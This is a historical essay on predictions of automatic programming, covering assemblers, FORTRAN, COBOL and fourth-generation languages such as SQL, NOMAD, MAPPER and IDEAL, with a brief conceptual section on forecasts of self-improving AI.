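# Earlier predictions of automatic programming and self-improving AI, and how they fared

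## What "automatic programming" has meant

Automatic programming means having a computer do part of the programming work that people do at the time. The phrase dates from the 1940s, when programmers fed instructions to computers as holes in paper tape. It was still in use in 2026, for software that an AI model writes under a person's direction. In between, engineers and researchers applied it to compilers, systems that derive programs from logic, and much else. The phrase came with forecasts that machines would soon write their own programs, or that users would soon need no programmers. Forecasts of self-improving AI also depend on machines being able to write programs, since an AI is itself a program, and a machine that can write programs could in principle write a better version of itself.

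### One calculation at three levels

A computer's processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as fetching a number from storage or adding two numbers. Each instruction is itself a number, and a program written in these numbers is called machine code. Suppose a payroll clerk wants to calculate a worker's pay, which is hours times the hourly rate, plus a bonus. The left-hand column below shows a machine-code program for this on an invented machine, where the first two digits of an instruction stand for the operation and the last three for a place in storage. The middle column shows the same program in assembly language.

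| Machine code | Assembly language | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 500 | LOAD HOURS | Fetch the number of hours |
| 14 501 | MULT RATE | Multiply it by the hourly rate |
| 12 502 | ADD BONUS | Add the bonus |
| 11 503 | STORE PAY | Put the result in storage |

Whoever writes the left-hand column has to supply every detail, including the number that means "multiply", the location of the hourly rate, and the order of the steps. In a long program, storage locations are the most troublesome detail, because one extra instruction in the middle can shift everything after it, and the programmer must then correct every reference to what has moved. An assembler, the program that turns the middle column into the left-hand one, handles this bookkeeping but little else. Assembly language is "normally one-to-one" with the processor's instructions, according to ACM Queue's *Languages, Levels, Libraries, and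 Longevity* (2004), so a person still has to work out every step.

In a high-level language the whole program is one line:

    PAY = HOURS * RATE + BONUS

A compiler translates this line into machine code, choosing which instructions to use, in what order, and where to keep intermediate results. Early compilers already did this fairly well. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gives the example of a formula containing B/2 twice. The compiler for FORTRAN, the language Backus's team had built at IBM, produced code that calculated B/2 only once. On average, one FORTRAN statement yielded about seven machine instructions.

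The programmer still supplies the method of calculation. A specification states what a program must do but leaves the method open, and a program that meets it is an implementation. For the pay formula, the specification and the implementation are nearly the same, but they differ more when several methods would work. For example, "List the workers from best paid to worst paid" is a specification. One implementation compares neighbours in the list and swaps them until no pair is out of order. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, which is far faster for a long list. A machine that found a good method from the specification would have relieved programmers of a decision that an ordinary compiler leaves to them.

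### From paper tape to language models

David Parnas, a researcher in software engineering, traced the phrase to "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?", a paper Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site. Programmers at the time punched the holes in the tape themselves, and Parnas had seen some of them correct a program by sticking a patch on the tape. Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible and described an assembler. The programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes.

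In May 1954, more than 200 people attended a US Navy symposium on automatic programming in Washington, organised by the programmer Grace Hopper, according to History of Information's *Grace Hopper Organizes the First Symposium on Software*. People in computing then used the term in different ways. Some meant easily remembered operation codes and named storage locations, as Backus (1981) recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*. Others meant fetching ready-made routines from a library and filling in the addresses of the numbers to work on. The most popular systems made the real computer behave like a more convenient imaginary one, with built-in operations that the real one lacked, but they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten.

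In June a committee under Hopper tried to standardize the vocabulary. *First Glossary of Programming Terminology* (Adams, Backus and colleagues, 1954) defined programming as planning a computation "from the asking of a question to the delivery of the results", and coding, more narrowly, as writing out the successive computer operations. It classed compilers under "automatic coding" and reserved "automatic programming" for any technique in which the computer helps to plan a problem as well as code it, so a compiler alone did not qualify. Speaking at Louisiana State University the next February, Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, explained that every problem goes through analysis, programming, coding, debugging, production running and evaluation, and that the computer could not help at all with analysis.

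The distinction did not last. Backus had sat on the committee, yet four years later he put "automatic programming" in the title of a paper about a compiler. Perlis (1959), in *Symposium on automatic programming*, then defined the whole field as transforming "problem oriented command languages into machine language codes". In five years, "automatic programming" had come to mean what the committee called automatic coding. The term no longer covered planning, but an outsider who heard that programming was now automatic could easily suppose that planning was too.

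Once compilers were common, the term shifted again to mean automating higher-level work. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, from the research institute SRI, notes that assemblers and compilers had already taken over many programming tasks but left the programmer to design algorithms, which researchers now aimed to automate. *Automatic Programming*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture note, defines the term in this newer sense as the generation of programs by computer from a specification. For a long time the main technique was deduction, in which the machine derives the program by logical steps. According to *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025), large language models trained on source code have since become the predominant method. In that work, the model receives each task as a description in ordinary language,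 with sample inputs and their expected outputs.

In early 2026 the programmer antirez, creator of the database Redis, revived the phrase "automatic programming" in a new sense, to mean producing software with AI while steering the design throughout, sometimes down to how a single function should work. In "vibe coding", by contrast, the user describes what they want in general terms and then only reports what fails. "Programming is now automatic, vision is not (yet)," antirez wrote. Hopper's committee might have considered vision a large part of programming.

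### Two ways of misreading the record

Some supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield, hoped that automatic programming would supply its software. Parnas answered in 1985 that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Mohammadi and colleagues quote the remark with approval and call automatic programming a "fleeting concept" that is relative to the technology and market demands of the day.

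Parnas was right about assemblers and compilers. His remark is less informative about later systems, because hardly any system could contradict it. A logical formula, a handful of examples or a paragraph of English can each be called a higher-level language. The remark also doesn't address how much of the work moves from the person to the machine, which is what the forecasts were about.

In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) called automatic programming "a moving target" that shifts as expectations rise. By 1992 nobody would have applied the term to an assembler or a compiler, but they argued that it was quite appropriate in the 1950s, and that Fortran was arguably a greater step forward than anything that had happened since.

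If they are right, the usual account undercounts the successes. A forecaster in 1950 might have expected machines to do most of the translation into machine code that then filled a programmer's day. Backus reported in 1958 that at about sixty computer centres equipped for FORTRAN, the compiler was already producing more than half of the machine instructions. The forecaster would have been right, so completely that few people now think of this translation as programming.

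The opposite mistake is to overrate a modest tool because of its label. Backus remembered "visionaries" of the early 1950s who advertised their systems as having "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". The systems often turned out to do clerical work inefficiently and with many exceptions, and they were hard to use. By 1954 this overselling, together with the slowness of the early systems, had persuaded most programmers that no machine could write efficient programs. IBM proved them wrong in April 1957, when it began distributing a compiler that wrote efficient programs.

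Judging a prediction fairly therefore requires knowing what the term meant when the forecaster used it and how much of that period's programming work the machine was supposed to do. By this measure, compilers were a large success compared with the programming practice of 1950, but they did not fulfill a promise that the machine would plan the program.

### From programs that write programs to AI that improves itself

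The two kinds of forecast were linked early. Backus ended his 1958 paper with a section on "the mechanization of thought processes", meaning information processing that would be called thinking if a person did it. He expected this work and automatic programming to help each other. Devising an efficient program for a complex task arguably takes thought, so better methods of mechanising thought would let users get better programs from shorter requests. Automatic programming, in turn, would make it feasible to build the very large programs that research on machine thinking needed. His example was a program for proving geometry theorems, which its builders expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some FORTRAN users felt that they could hardly have written such programs if they had also had to cope with machine coding.

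This is a feedback loop, but people design both the thinking program and the next compiler. People also supply the design in a more literal case from Perlis's symposium, where John Carr pointed out that a compiler running on an existing computer could help produce a compiler for a new one. Backus doubted that the new compiler would be efficient without much more work. Whatever its quality, such a compiler is a translation of a human design, and running the process again does not improve that design.

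Forecasts of self-improving AI predict that AI will design its own successors without people. The argument is roughly that if the first capable AI, made by human programmers and researchers, can do their work as well as they can, it can design a somewhat better successor. That successor would also be better at designing AI, so the next improvement would be larger or come sooner. An intelligence explosion is this process running at increasing speed. A seed AI is a system built to start the process by understanding and improving its own design, beginning at or below human ability. The singularity, in the sense relevant here, is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee.

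The self-improvement argument requires more than a machine that can code. Coding is the third stage in Hopper's list, and a machine could be excellent at it but unable to work out which changes to its own design would be improvements, or how to test them. Progress in automatic programming is therefore evidence for self-improvement only to the extent that it also reaches the earlier stages, so a forecaster can be right about automatic programming and still be badly wrong about self-improvement.

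### Three claims in one forecast

A forecast of either kind may contain up to three claims: what the technique will do, what will happen to programmers, and by when. Any one can be wrong even if the others are right, so each needs its own score.

At the 1959 symposium, Gorn said that a compiler might take 30 person-years to write with the techniques of the day, 3 with techniques under development, and perhaps only 3 person-months in five years' time. This forecast was about technique, not jobs, and it was specific enough that anybody could have checked it in 1964. Its weak point is the starting figure, because if that is too high, part of the predicted improvement requires no advance in technique. Backus objected that much of the 30 person-years quoted for FORTRAN had gone into studying how to make a compiler efficient, work that falls most heavily on whoever goes first. His own paper of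 the year before had put the work on the FORTRAN translator at about 18 person-years.

A. J. Mayne, a British participant, predicted that automatic programming would still leave a need for many programmers, particularly in commercial and economic work, but he gave no date. He thought programmers would probably have to be more intelligent than before, while people who only used the new simplified codes would need to know much less about the machine.

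The most sweeping promise is what Rich and Waters called the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, which they set out in order to attack. A user who knows only the application, such as accounting, writes a brief requirement. A system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program without human help, and there is no more programming for people to do. The claim that programming jobs will disappear depends on the claim about the technique, which could be partly true even if the jobs remain. Rich and Waters mention tools that let users draw a data-entry screen and then generate the code behind it. These tools succeeded in a narrow field but left plenty of other programming to do. The promise also has no date, so its defenders can answer every disappointment by saying that it hasn't been fulfilled yet.

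What we can learn from a past error depends on which of the three claims failed. If a forecaster was wrong only about the date, the idea of what machines could do was sound, and a later forecaster might reasonably borrow it while distrusting the timing. A forecaster who was right about what machines could do but wrong about jobs misjudged something else, such as how much more software people would want once it became cheaper to make.

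## The first compilers, FORTRAN and COBOL

In 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and half of the computer's time. Where the programmers and the computer cost the same, programmers and debugging runs together accounted for as much as 75 cents of every dollar. Backus expected programmers' share of the cost to grow as computers got cheaper. He wrote to his boss at IBM, probably in December 1953, proposing a practical automatic programming system for the 704, the company's next large scientific computer.

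At least three compilers were already running by then. Alick Glennie had written one in Manchester, Hopper's group had its A-2, and Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had one at MIT that accepted ordinary algebra. These early systems saved programmers time but used the computer inefficiently. The MIT compiler slowed its computer down about tenfold.

Part of the reason was that most computers had no built-in instructions for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by letting the decimal point move. They ran a slow subroutine for each such operation instead, and programs spent so much time in these subroutines that inefficiency elsewhere was hardly noticeable. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster. It also had index registers, small stores whose contents adjust the address in an instruction, so that one instruction can work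 through a whole list of numbers. The older systems had existed largely to provide these two features. A new system for the 704 would have to offer something else, and any inefficiency in its programs would be obvious.

### The sceptics

Backus blamed programmers' resistance to automatic programming on professional pride as well as earlier overselling. His *Programming in America in the 1950s* described many programmers of the time as a "priesthood" whose members thought their skills far too complex for ordinary mortals. They welcomed simple aids for clerical drudgery but met plans to open programming to more people with "hostility and derision".

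Because Backus won this argument, his description of the losing side may be unkind, but some evidence from the time supports it. At the Navy symposium of May 1954, J. H. Brown and John Carr reported that many professional users strongly opposed even letting people enter decimal numbers, because they thought the uninitiated should not be instructing machines at all. The MIT compiler got less than three pages of a 28-page paper at the same symposium, then almost disappeared from the literature for years. According to *Transcript of Presentation*, JAN Lee, who chaired a 1978 session on FORTRAN's history, admitted there to "steadfastly resisting" algebraic languages as late as 1959.

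The sceptics also had good reasons. In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. These customers had heard glowing descriptions of earlier systems that turned out to have peculiar restrictions nobody had mentioned. They especially disbelieved the claim that FORTRAN would produce efficient programs, and almost none of them offered suggestions. Backus conceded in 1978 that their doubts were "not really unreasonable".

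### What IBM promised

In a preliminary report of November 1954, IBM (1954) wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and that solving a problem should therefore cost less than half of what it would without such a system. The report put coding in a separate category from "analysis and programming", much as Hopper's committee had done in its glossary that June, so it was not predicting the end of programming, though it can read that way today.

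IBM also gave the cost of each category. Of every dollar spent on an average problem, less than 25 cents went to analysis and programming, more than 25 cents to people coding and debugging, about 25 cents to machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents to the final run. Without the coding and debugging costs, a little less than half the dollar remained, hence the promise of "less than half the cost". That remainder still included paying people to decide how to solve the problem.

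On the 704, coding would include arranging the loops and keeping track of what was in each index register. *Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of MIT course notes, classifies coding, typing and debugging as "essentially routine operations" that a computer could in principle take over. Grouping debugging with typing was a mistake that IBM also made.

IBM made other promises that were easier to check. It said that a FORTRAN program would run about as fast as one laboriously coded by hand, and that after an hour's course the average programmer would fully understand a procedure written in the language. It also said that a much wider range of people would be able to use the 704, since much of what they needed to know was mathematics they had already learned. IBM expected each of its future computers to have a similar system, which would make it cheaper to move programs to a new machine.

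The claim about coding and debugging had become more modest by the time the compiler was ready. According to *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957), the original expectation was that this work would fall to less than one-fifth of what it had been. In its primer for new users, IBM said only that the system should "reduce substantially" the time needed to produce an efficient program.

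### How the compiler worked

The FORTRAN compiler had six parts, which its builders called sections. To see what each did, suppose that the payroll clerk now has 100 workers. HOURS, RATE and PAY become lists of 100 numbers each, and everybody gets the same bonus. The core of the program is two lines:

    DO 5 I = 1, 100
    5 PAY(I) = HOURS(I) * RATE(I) + BONUS

The DO statement repeats everything down to the line numbered 5, first with I equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 100. The I in brackets is a subscript that picks out one worker's entry in a list.

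**Section 1** read the program once and classified each statement. For a formula, it had to find the order of operations that algebra leaves unspoken, such as multiplying before adding. It did this by breaking the formula into small definitions, one for each intermediate result. In the payroll formula, the final result is "product plus BONUS" and the product is "HOURS times RATE". Reading the definitions from the last to the first gives a correct order of calculation. The method at first produced many pointless definitions, and a clean-up step then removed them. For the expression A + B^C × (E + F), it made ten definitions and kept four. It also removed repeated calculations, and avoided storing a result that the next instruction was about to use. In the invented assembly language of the earlier payroll example, the output would be:

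    LOAD HOURS(I)
    MULT RATE(I)
    ADD BONUS
    STORE PAY(I)

At this stage, the three instructions that refer to I had only a label for an index register, and the compiler had not yet assigned a real one.

**Section 2** dealt with the loop. It added instructions to set the index at the start, advance it after each worker, and stop after the hundredth. This is easy for a single list, but tables are harder. If the clerk records hours by worker and by day, the position of the entry for worker I on day J depends on I plus 100 times J. Calculating this from scratch takes a multiplication for every entry. A good human coder would notice that moving on one day moves the position by 100, and would just add 100. Section 2 scanned the whole program for such patterns and moved calculations out of the inner loops where it could. The number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number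 of subscripts, which was a main reason FORTRAN allowed no more than three.

Section 3 merged the output of the first two sections into a complete program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, although the real machine had three.

**Section 4** estimated how often each part of the program would run. It divided the program into "basic blocks", stretches with one way in and one way out, and simulated a run, using random numbers to choose the direction of each branch. The programmer could supply estimates. IBM's 1954 report gives the example of a condition that the programmer expects to hold 10,000 times and fail 400 times. In the payroll program, the block containing the formula runs 100 times for each time the loop starts.

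Section 5 used these estimates to fit the program onto three registers, starting with the busiest paths. When it needed a value that no register held, it looked ahead in the program to find which register's contents it could replace with the least extra work. It therefore kept the extra instructions for saving and reloading registers, as far as possible, in parts of the program that seldom ran. The payroll loop needs only one index, which can stay in a register throughout.

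**Section 6** turned the result into binary machine code, and added any library routines that the program needed, such as those for printing.

Translating formulas was a fairly small part of the work on the FORTRAN compiler. According to Backus and colleagues, its six sections came to about 24,000 instructions, and sections 2, 4 and 5, which handled loops and registers, made up 14,000 of them. Alan Perlis liked to say in talks that one of his graduate students had written a compiler in a single summer, and that he couldn't see why FORTRAN had needed 25 person-years. This annoyed Backus, because the student's compiler, called IT, made no attempt to optimise its output. The comparison suggests that by the mid-1950s a small team could automate plain translation with fairly little effort.

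The first compiled programs, in 1956, surprised the team that had built the compiler. The code was sometimes so different from the original that they assumed the compiler had made an error, but when they studied the program, they found that it was correct. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one place and several groups of them in another. Backus thought that no later compiler handled loops as well as section 2 of the FORTRAN compiler until the middle or late 1960s.

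### What users got

In the first FORTRAN programs, each statement produced about 4 to 20 machine instructions. Coding was also roughly 4 to 20 times faster, though Backus and colleagues warned that the time savings were hard to estimate. In one job they described, a programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and wrote 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but the programmer used the output to find the faulty statement, rewrote it, and got a correct program. The programmer estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

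This was a favourable case, as the people who reported it partly admitted when they said that one case chosen by a system's authors is rarely a good measure. The compiler produced an average of 21 instructions per statement, about three times FORTRAN's average. The case also shows what was wrong with the promise about debugging. The compiler prevented mistakes in addresses and registers, and it could catch a missing comma, but it could not detect that a legal formula was wrong for the problem.

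Better evidence on cost comes from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of programmers' hours and machine time. Backus reported in 1958 that its average cost per debugged instruction was about one-fourth as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. The comparison was between different jobs, and the company was not neutral, but the estimate could be far off and FORTRAN would still be cheaper. Users also found that FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones, which sceptics had found the hardest promise to believe.

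FORTRAN spread quickly. In April 1958, a year after IBM released the compiler, a survey of 26 computer centres with a 704 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems, and many used it for 80 percent or more. By that autumn, it accounted for over half of all machine instructions. That figure somewhat overstates its share of programmers' time, because an hour spent on FORTRAN yields many more instructions than an hour of hand coding. George Ryckman said, in remarks that precede *Transcript of Question and Answer Session*, that FORTRAN grew to "virtually 100%" of the computing at General Motors' research laboratories and was still half of the load in 1978.

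### Hopper's compilers and COBOL

FORTRAN was for scientists and engineers, and in 1958 Backus was cautious about the separate market for payroll, billing and stock control. He thought the existing languages for business data processing were often too rigid and too wordy. He also wrote that business users needed fast programs more than scientists did, and that efficiency was harder to achieve for them.

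Hopper had been working towards this market from a simpler starting point. Her A-2 compiler of early 1954 built programs from routines people had already written. For each operation, the user named a routine and gave the storage locations of its inputs and result. An abbreviated form let one word stand for up to seven. The user assigned these locations by hand, but the compiler inserted them into the routines, split the program into pieces that fit in the machine's small memory, and arranged for the pieces to load in turn. This description comes from Backus, a competitor, who relied on one unclear article and acknowledged that he might have misjudged the system. A-2 had a neater set of instructions by 1955.

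Hopper's group then took a much larger step with FLOW-MATIC, a language for business data processing on the UNIVAC computer, whose commands were English words such as COMPARE and TRANSFER. Hopper thought that people in business were not used to mathematical symbols and should not have to learn them. In May 1959 about forty people from computer manufacturers, large users and the US government met at the Pentagon to plan a common business language that would run on any maker's machine. Most of them wanted it to use as much simple English as possible. They also wanted to widen the range of people who could state problems to a computer, even if the language lost some power as a result. A committee drew up the language, COBOL, by the end of that year, borrowing heavily from FLOW-MATIC. In COBOL, the pay calculation for one worker could read:

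    MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY.
    ADD BONUS TO PAY.

COBOL's designers mostly hoped that managers would read programs rather than write them. Jean Sammet, who sat on the committee, wrote in a 1969 history of programming languages that COBOL was intended for two groups of users. The first was fairly inexperienced programmers, and the second, which included managers, was anybody who needed to understand a program that somebody else had written.

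In practice, professional programmers in companies' data-processing departments wrote COBOL, and for many it was the main language of their careers. Most of the difficulty lay in specifying the data and the procedure exactly. Before the two sentences above can run, someone has to describe every file and every item in it, down to the number of digits, and decide what happens when a worker has no time card or has two. A manager might know the right answer, but would have to think of the question and then fit the answer into the order of operations. This is planning in the sense of Hopper's glossary, and COBOL left it to people, as FORTRAN did.

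COBOL's spread is also weaker evidence than FORTRAN's that users found the language worthwhile. The US Defense Department, an enormous customer, would soon normally buy or rent a computer only if it had a COBOL compiler, so manufacturers had a strong reason to supply one whatever programmers thought of it.

### How the forecasts came out

The forecast about technique was largely right but was weakest on debugging, about which Backus later called his team "hopelessly optimistic." The 1954 report made no special provision for finding errors in formulas. It suggested that programmers check their work by reconstructing the problem from the FORTRAN text. The first release had only weak checks for faulty statements.

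The promise to halve costs was nearly met. Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem in assembly language. If FORTRAN cut that portion to a quarter of its former cost, the total would fall to between 44 and 63 percent of its old level. The promise would then hold where programming and debugging had made up close to three-quarters of the total, and fall a bit short where they had made up closer to half. IBM was also right that the language would outlive the 704. By late 1958, about 265 centres with a smaller IBM computer, the 650, had asked for a version, and versions for two more machines were nearly finished.

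In talks to customers, Backus's team said the compiler would be ready in about six months. This remained the official estimate until the compiler was finished, more than two years later. The team knew more about the project than anyone else and had already designed most of the language, but they had not yet discovered the index register problem, which required two unplanned sections of the compiler.

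IBM forecast less labour per problem but did not claim that there would be fewer programmers, and their number grew in the following decades. The forecast that more people would be able to program was correct, at least for people with some mathematics. One aim had been to let scientists and engineers write their own programs, and by early 1957, before a teaching manual existed, people who were not programmers had already learned FORTRAN in courses of one to three days. The priesthood had been wrong to think that only its members could produce an efficient program. They lost their monopoly on coding, but there was plenty of other work for them.

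Looking back, Backus called the languages of the late 1970s "very weak programming aids" and complained that they still made programmers think about addresses and single words of storage instead of the overall result. He believed that far more powerful languages would already be in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently, and that the next revolution in programming would not come until someone did.

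## Fourth-generation languages and development without programmers

In the early 1980s many companies wanted far more programs than their COBOL programmers could write. According to INPUT's market research report *The Opportunities of Fourth Generation Languages* (1983), the waiting list was often three years or longer. INPUT thought there was probably an invisible list of about the same size, made up of small jobs that people no longer bothered to request. Corcoran and Macmillan's *A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages* (1982) describes a hypothetical manager who needs a marketing report for tomorrow's board meeting and learns that the data-processing department cannot schedule it for two years.

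James Martin, a British consultant who had worked at IBM, proposed in his book *Application Development Without Programmers* that the people who needed applications build them themselves, using what he called fourth-generation languages, or 4GLs. The first three generations were machine code, assembly language, and languages such as COBOL.

### Martin's argument

*Application development without programmers* (Willison, 2025) quotes Martin's preface at some length. Martin argued that because computers had become cheaper than people and the number of programmers per computer was falling fast, most computers would "have to work at least in part without programmers". He expected many data-processing professionals to resist because the new methods would change the nature of their jobs.

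Others had already reached similar conclusions. *End Users as Application Developers* (*MIS Quarterly*, 1979) assumed that companies could not hire enough staff and proposed removing the programmer as "middle man". *'Programming' by End Users* (*EDP Analyzer*, 1981) described large and small companies where users handled their own queries and reports, and even built some complete applications.

The shortage was real, but Martin's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The number of programmers can rise while the number per computer falls, as long as the number of computers rises faster. Martin also seems to have assumed that each computer would need its own programmers. Most computers today do work without them, as he predicted, but mostly because their owners run software that somebody else wrote once and sold many times. Writing that software gave programmers more work.

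Corcoran and Macmillan repeated an even bolder extrapolation, that industry would soon need about 24 million programmers, as many as California had people. They called this clearly impossible. The extrapolation was a good reason to expect some change in how people got their software, but not to expect any particular change.

### Saying what, not how

Most 4GLs were "non-procedural". The user states which data to use, which conditions they must meet and how the result should look, and the system works out the steps. SQL, a query language that came out of IBM's research on databases, is the best-known example. Suppose a sales manager wants the total sales for each region in March. In SQL the request is:

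    SELECT REGION, SUM(AMOUNT)
    FROM SALES
    WHERE SALE_MONTH = 3
    GROUP BY REGION

A COBOL programmer would have had to spell out roughly the following.

| Line of the query | Steps in the COBOL program |
|---|---|
| FROM SALES | Describe the sales file and every item in it. Open it, read one record at a time, recognise the end, close it. |
| WHERE SALE_MONTH = 3 | Test each record, and skip it if the sale was not in March. |
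| GROUP BY REGION | Sort the records by region. Compare each one with the record before it, to notice where a new region starts. |
| SELECT REGION, SUM(AMOUNT) | Keep a running total. At each new region, print the old total and go back to zero. Print the last total after the file ends. |

A programmer can get the COBOL version wrong in several ways. There is no earlier region to print when the program reads the first record, and forgetting the final step leaves the last region unprinted.

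The database system also chooses the access path, or how it gets to the data. It can read every sale and discard those from other months, or, if it has an index of sales by month, go straight to the March ones. The index is faster when March accounts for a small part of a large file, but reading straight through is usually better when most of the sales are from March. The manager's request is the same either way. FORTRAN's compiler had made similar decisions, though about registers rather than whole files.

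Martin's test problem for such languages was to give a 6 percent raise to every engineer whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. He asked Nicholas Rawlings for a solution in a 4GL called NOMAD, and Rawlings wrote it in one statement. Rawlings recalled that Martin had brought solutions that took about a dozen pages in COBOL and a page or two in Mark IV, an older product.

These comparisons slightly overstate the 4GL's advantage because they leave out the work of describing the data, which somebody has to do before anyone can write the short version. Most 4GLs kept this description in a data dictionary that all the programs shared, so people did the work once instead of in every program.

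### A request the language did not foresee

Suppose the sales manager now wants refunds deducted from the region that made the original sale. This is still fairly easy if each refund record includes the number of the sale. But some customers have lost their receipts, and the manager wants to divide their refunds among all the regions in proportion to sales. The shares must be in whole cents and add up exactly to the amount refunded. If three regions with equal sales split a $100 refund, each takes $33.33 and one cent is left over.

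Somebody has to decide which region gets the leftover cent. The program then has to calculate the rounded shares, count the leftover cents and hand them out one at a time. The SQL of the 1980s had no direct way to express a procedure like this, whose steps must run in order. The manager could export the totals and finish by hand, ask a programmer for a COBOL routine, or try to use SQL in a way its designers had not planned for.

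Making a 4GL do a job it was poorly suited to could take a long time. Around 1990 the British analysts Martin Butler and Robin Bloor published an evaluation of 22 4GL products. According to Tech Monitor's summary of their report, one user had spent two weeks getting a product to produce bar codes, which would have taken an hour in a conventional language.

Vendors knew about the problem, and many added ordinary procedural commands. Corcoran and Macmillan noticed this as early as 1982 and called "nonprocedural" a marketing buzzword. A language with loops and conditions can do the refund calculation, but its user has to know how to program.

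### How much faster?

INPUT wrote in 1983 that a 4GL could accomplish a given task five or ten times faster than COBOL. It had interviewed more than a dozen vendors and 38 people at companies that were using or planning centres to support end users. These interviews recorded what buyers and sellers believed and did not include timed comparisons of two teams doing the same job.

The report also estimated that a 4GL typically saved 80 percent of staff time but needed at least 75 percent more computing power for the same output. A department that spent $50 of every $100 on staff and $50 on machines would save $40 on staff but spend at least $37.50 more on machines. It would therefore save at most $2.50 overall, although people would get their programs much sooner. INPUT expected the savings to grow as hardware got cheaper. It thought a department would more realistically keep all its staff,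 produce at least five times as much, and spend three times as much.

In Gray (1986), in *Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages*, the US National Bureau of Standards gave a small example of the difference. To print the names and addresses of customers in a range of zip codes took three lines in an imaginary 4GL and 19 lines in BASIC. Much of the BASIC dealt with opening and closing the file and with error messages, which a 4GL generally handles itself. This is a fair illustration of what the languages took over, but it is the kind of task they did best, and lines of code are not hours of work. Gray's verdict was that 4GLs were useful for suitable applications under sound management and had not proved a "panacea". She listed four areas of concern:

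- performance, including response times when many people use the system at once
- portability, since there were no standards for 4GLs and few people skilled in any one of them
- support, such as training and maintenance
- relevance to the organisation and the problem

Academic work tended to look at professional programmers, as in *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity* (Harel and McLean, 1985). Martin's boldest claim was about people who weren't programmers. Findings about programmers may not apply to them, because a programmer already knows how to break up a problem and check the answer, and an accountant might not.

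The best evidence that ordinary users could write their own programs came from companies that gave them help. EDP Analyzer (1981) reported that IBM Canada's "information centre" served more than 800 users, who accounted for a quarter of the company's computer use. Eleven analysts assisted them, or about one for every 73 users. If the users' programs were any good, this arrangement needed far fewer specialists, but it still needed some.

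INPUT was more doubtful by 1985, when its *Fourth Generation Languages Update* called the claims for 4GLs "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. INPUT had also been "forced to conclude" that the current products could contribute to quality problems serious enough to threaten the productivity gains.

### A railway and a motor-vehicle agency

The Santa Fe Railway came close to what Martin had in mind. In 1976 it became the first commercial user of MAPPER, a system from the computer maker Sperry Univac for storing and processing reports. Management decided it would be easier to teach railway staff to program than to teach programmers how a railway works. By 1982 the system had more than 2,500 terminals and was tracking over 68,000 cars in more than 175 rail yards, according to *MAPPER Reviewed*, a history from the VIP Club, a group for former employees of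 Sperry and related companies.

A set of Prentice Hall textbook slides (2002) puts productivity at eight times that of COBOL and support costs at half, but notes that the system needed more hardware. The slides don't explain how the factor of eight was measured, and vendors and textbooks tend to write about successful customers. Still, the railway ran its daily operations on the system for years, so the staff's programs must have been good enough for that.

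New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles had a very different experience. In 1983 the state gave the accounting firm Price Waterhouse a $6.5 million contract, without competitive bids, to build a new system for licences, registrations and violations. The programmers used IDEAL, a 4GL from Applied Data Research. Most of the people INPUT surveyed that year did not see 4GLs as a foundation for large transaction-processing systems like the one New Jersey was buying.

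John Singel, a technical adviser from Price Waterhouse, told a New Jersey Assembly committee what happened next (*Public Hearing before Assembly Law, Public Safety & Defense Committee*, 1985). In late October or early November 1984, with about half of the programming done, someone from Applied Data Research mentioned that response times might suffer with many terminals. Price Waterhouse ran tests with 40 terminals, then 70, 110 and about 150. In at least one test the system handled nearly the volume of transactions expected in real use. This misled the team, because IDEAL turned out to be much more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the amount of work they sent.

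The system went live in stages between January and June 1985 and could not keep up. By October, staff had been unable to enter 1.4 million transactions, according to the Asbury Park Press' *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985). Police could look up a driver's valid registration and not find it. A senior state lawyer called IDEAL "grossly inadequate" for the job. Price Waterhouse and Applied Data Research disagreed about whether anyone had given a warning beforehand.

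Price Waterhouse began rewriting the heaviest programs in COBOL, but not necessarily the rest. Singel explained that out of 100 overnight programs, six might use 90 percent of the machine's time. A program that ran for three minutes was probably better left in IDEAL, which was easier to maintain and change. Singel's firm had an interest in saving as much of its work as it could, but the reasoning is sound.

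These two cases test different parts of Martin's forecast. Professional consultants built the New Jersey system, so its failure is not evidence about users who program. It shows that in a system with many terminals, the convenience of a fourth-generation language could require far more extra computing power than INPUT's figure of 75 percent. At Santa Fe the users did program, and the railway paid for the hardware. MAPPER ran on two large multiprocessors, in a system worth more than $25 million.

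### What was left by 1990

According to Tech Monitor, salespeople had spent the decade telling COBOL developers that they would soon be redundant and that people who might not be programmers would build complex applications ten times faster. At the time of Butler and Bloor's report, COBOL still accounted for over 40 percent of new systems in the United States, and use of C, another conventional language, had boomed.

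Butler and Bloor found that 4GLs handled common functions well, such as updating a simple file, but often handled unusual ones poorly. Early products were slow and used a lot of memory. The two analysts recommended treating a 4GL as one of a set of tools that included a conventional language. They also recommended putting more effort into analysis and design, which many vendors had led customers to think they could skip.

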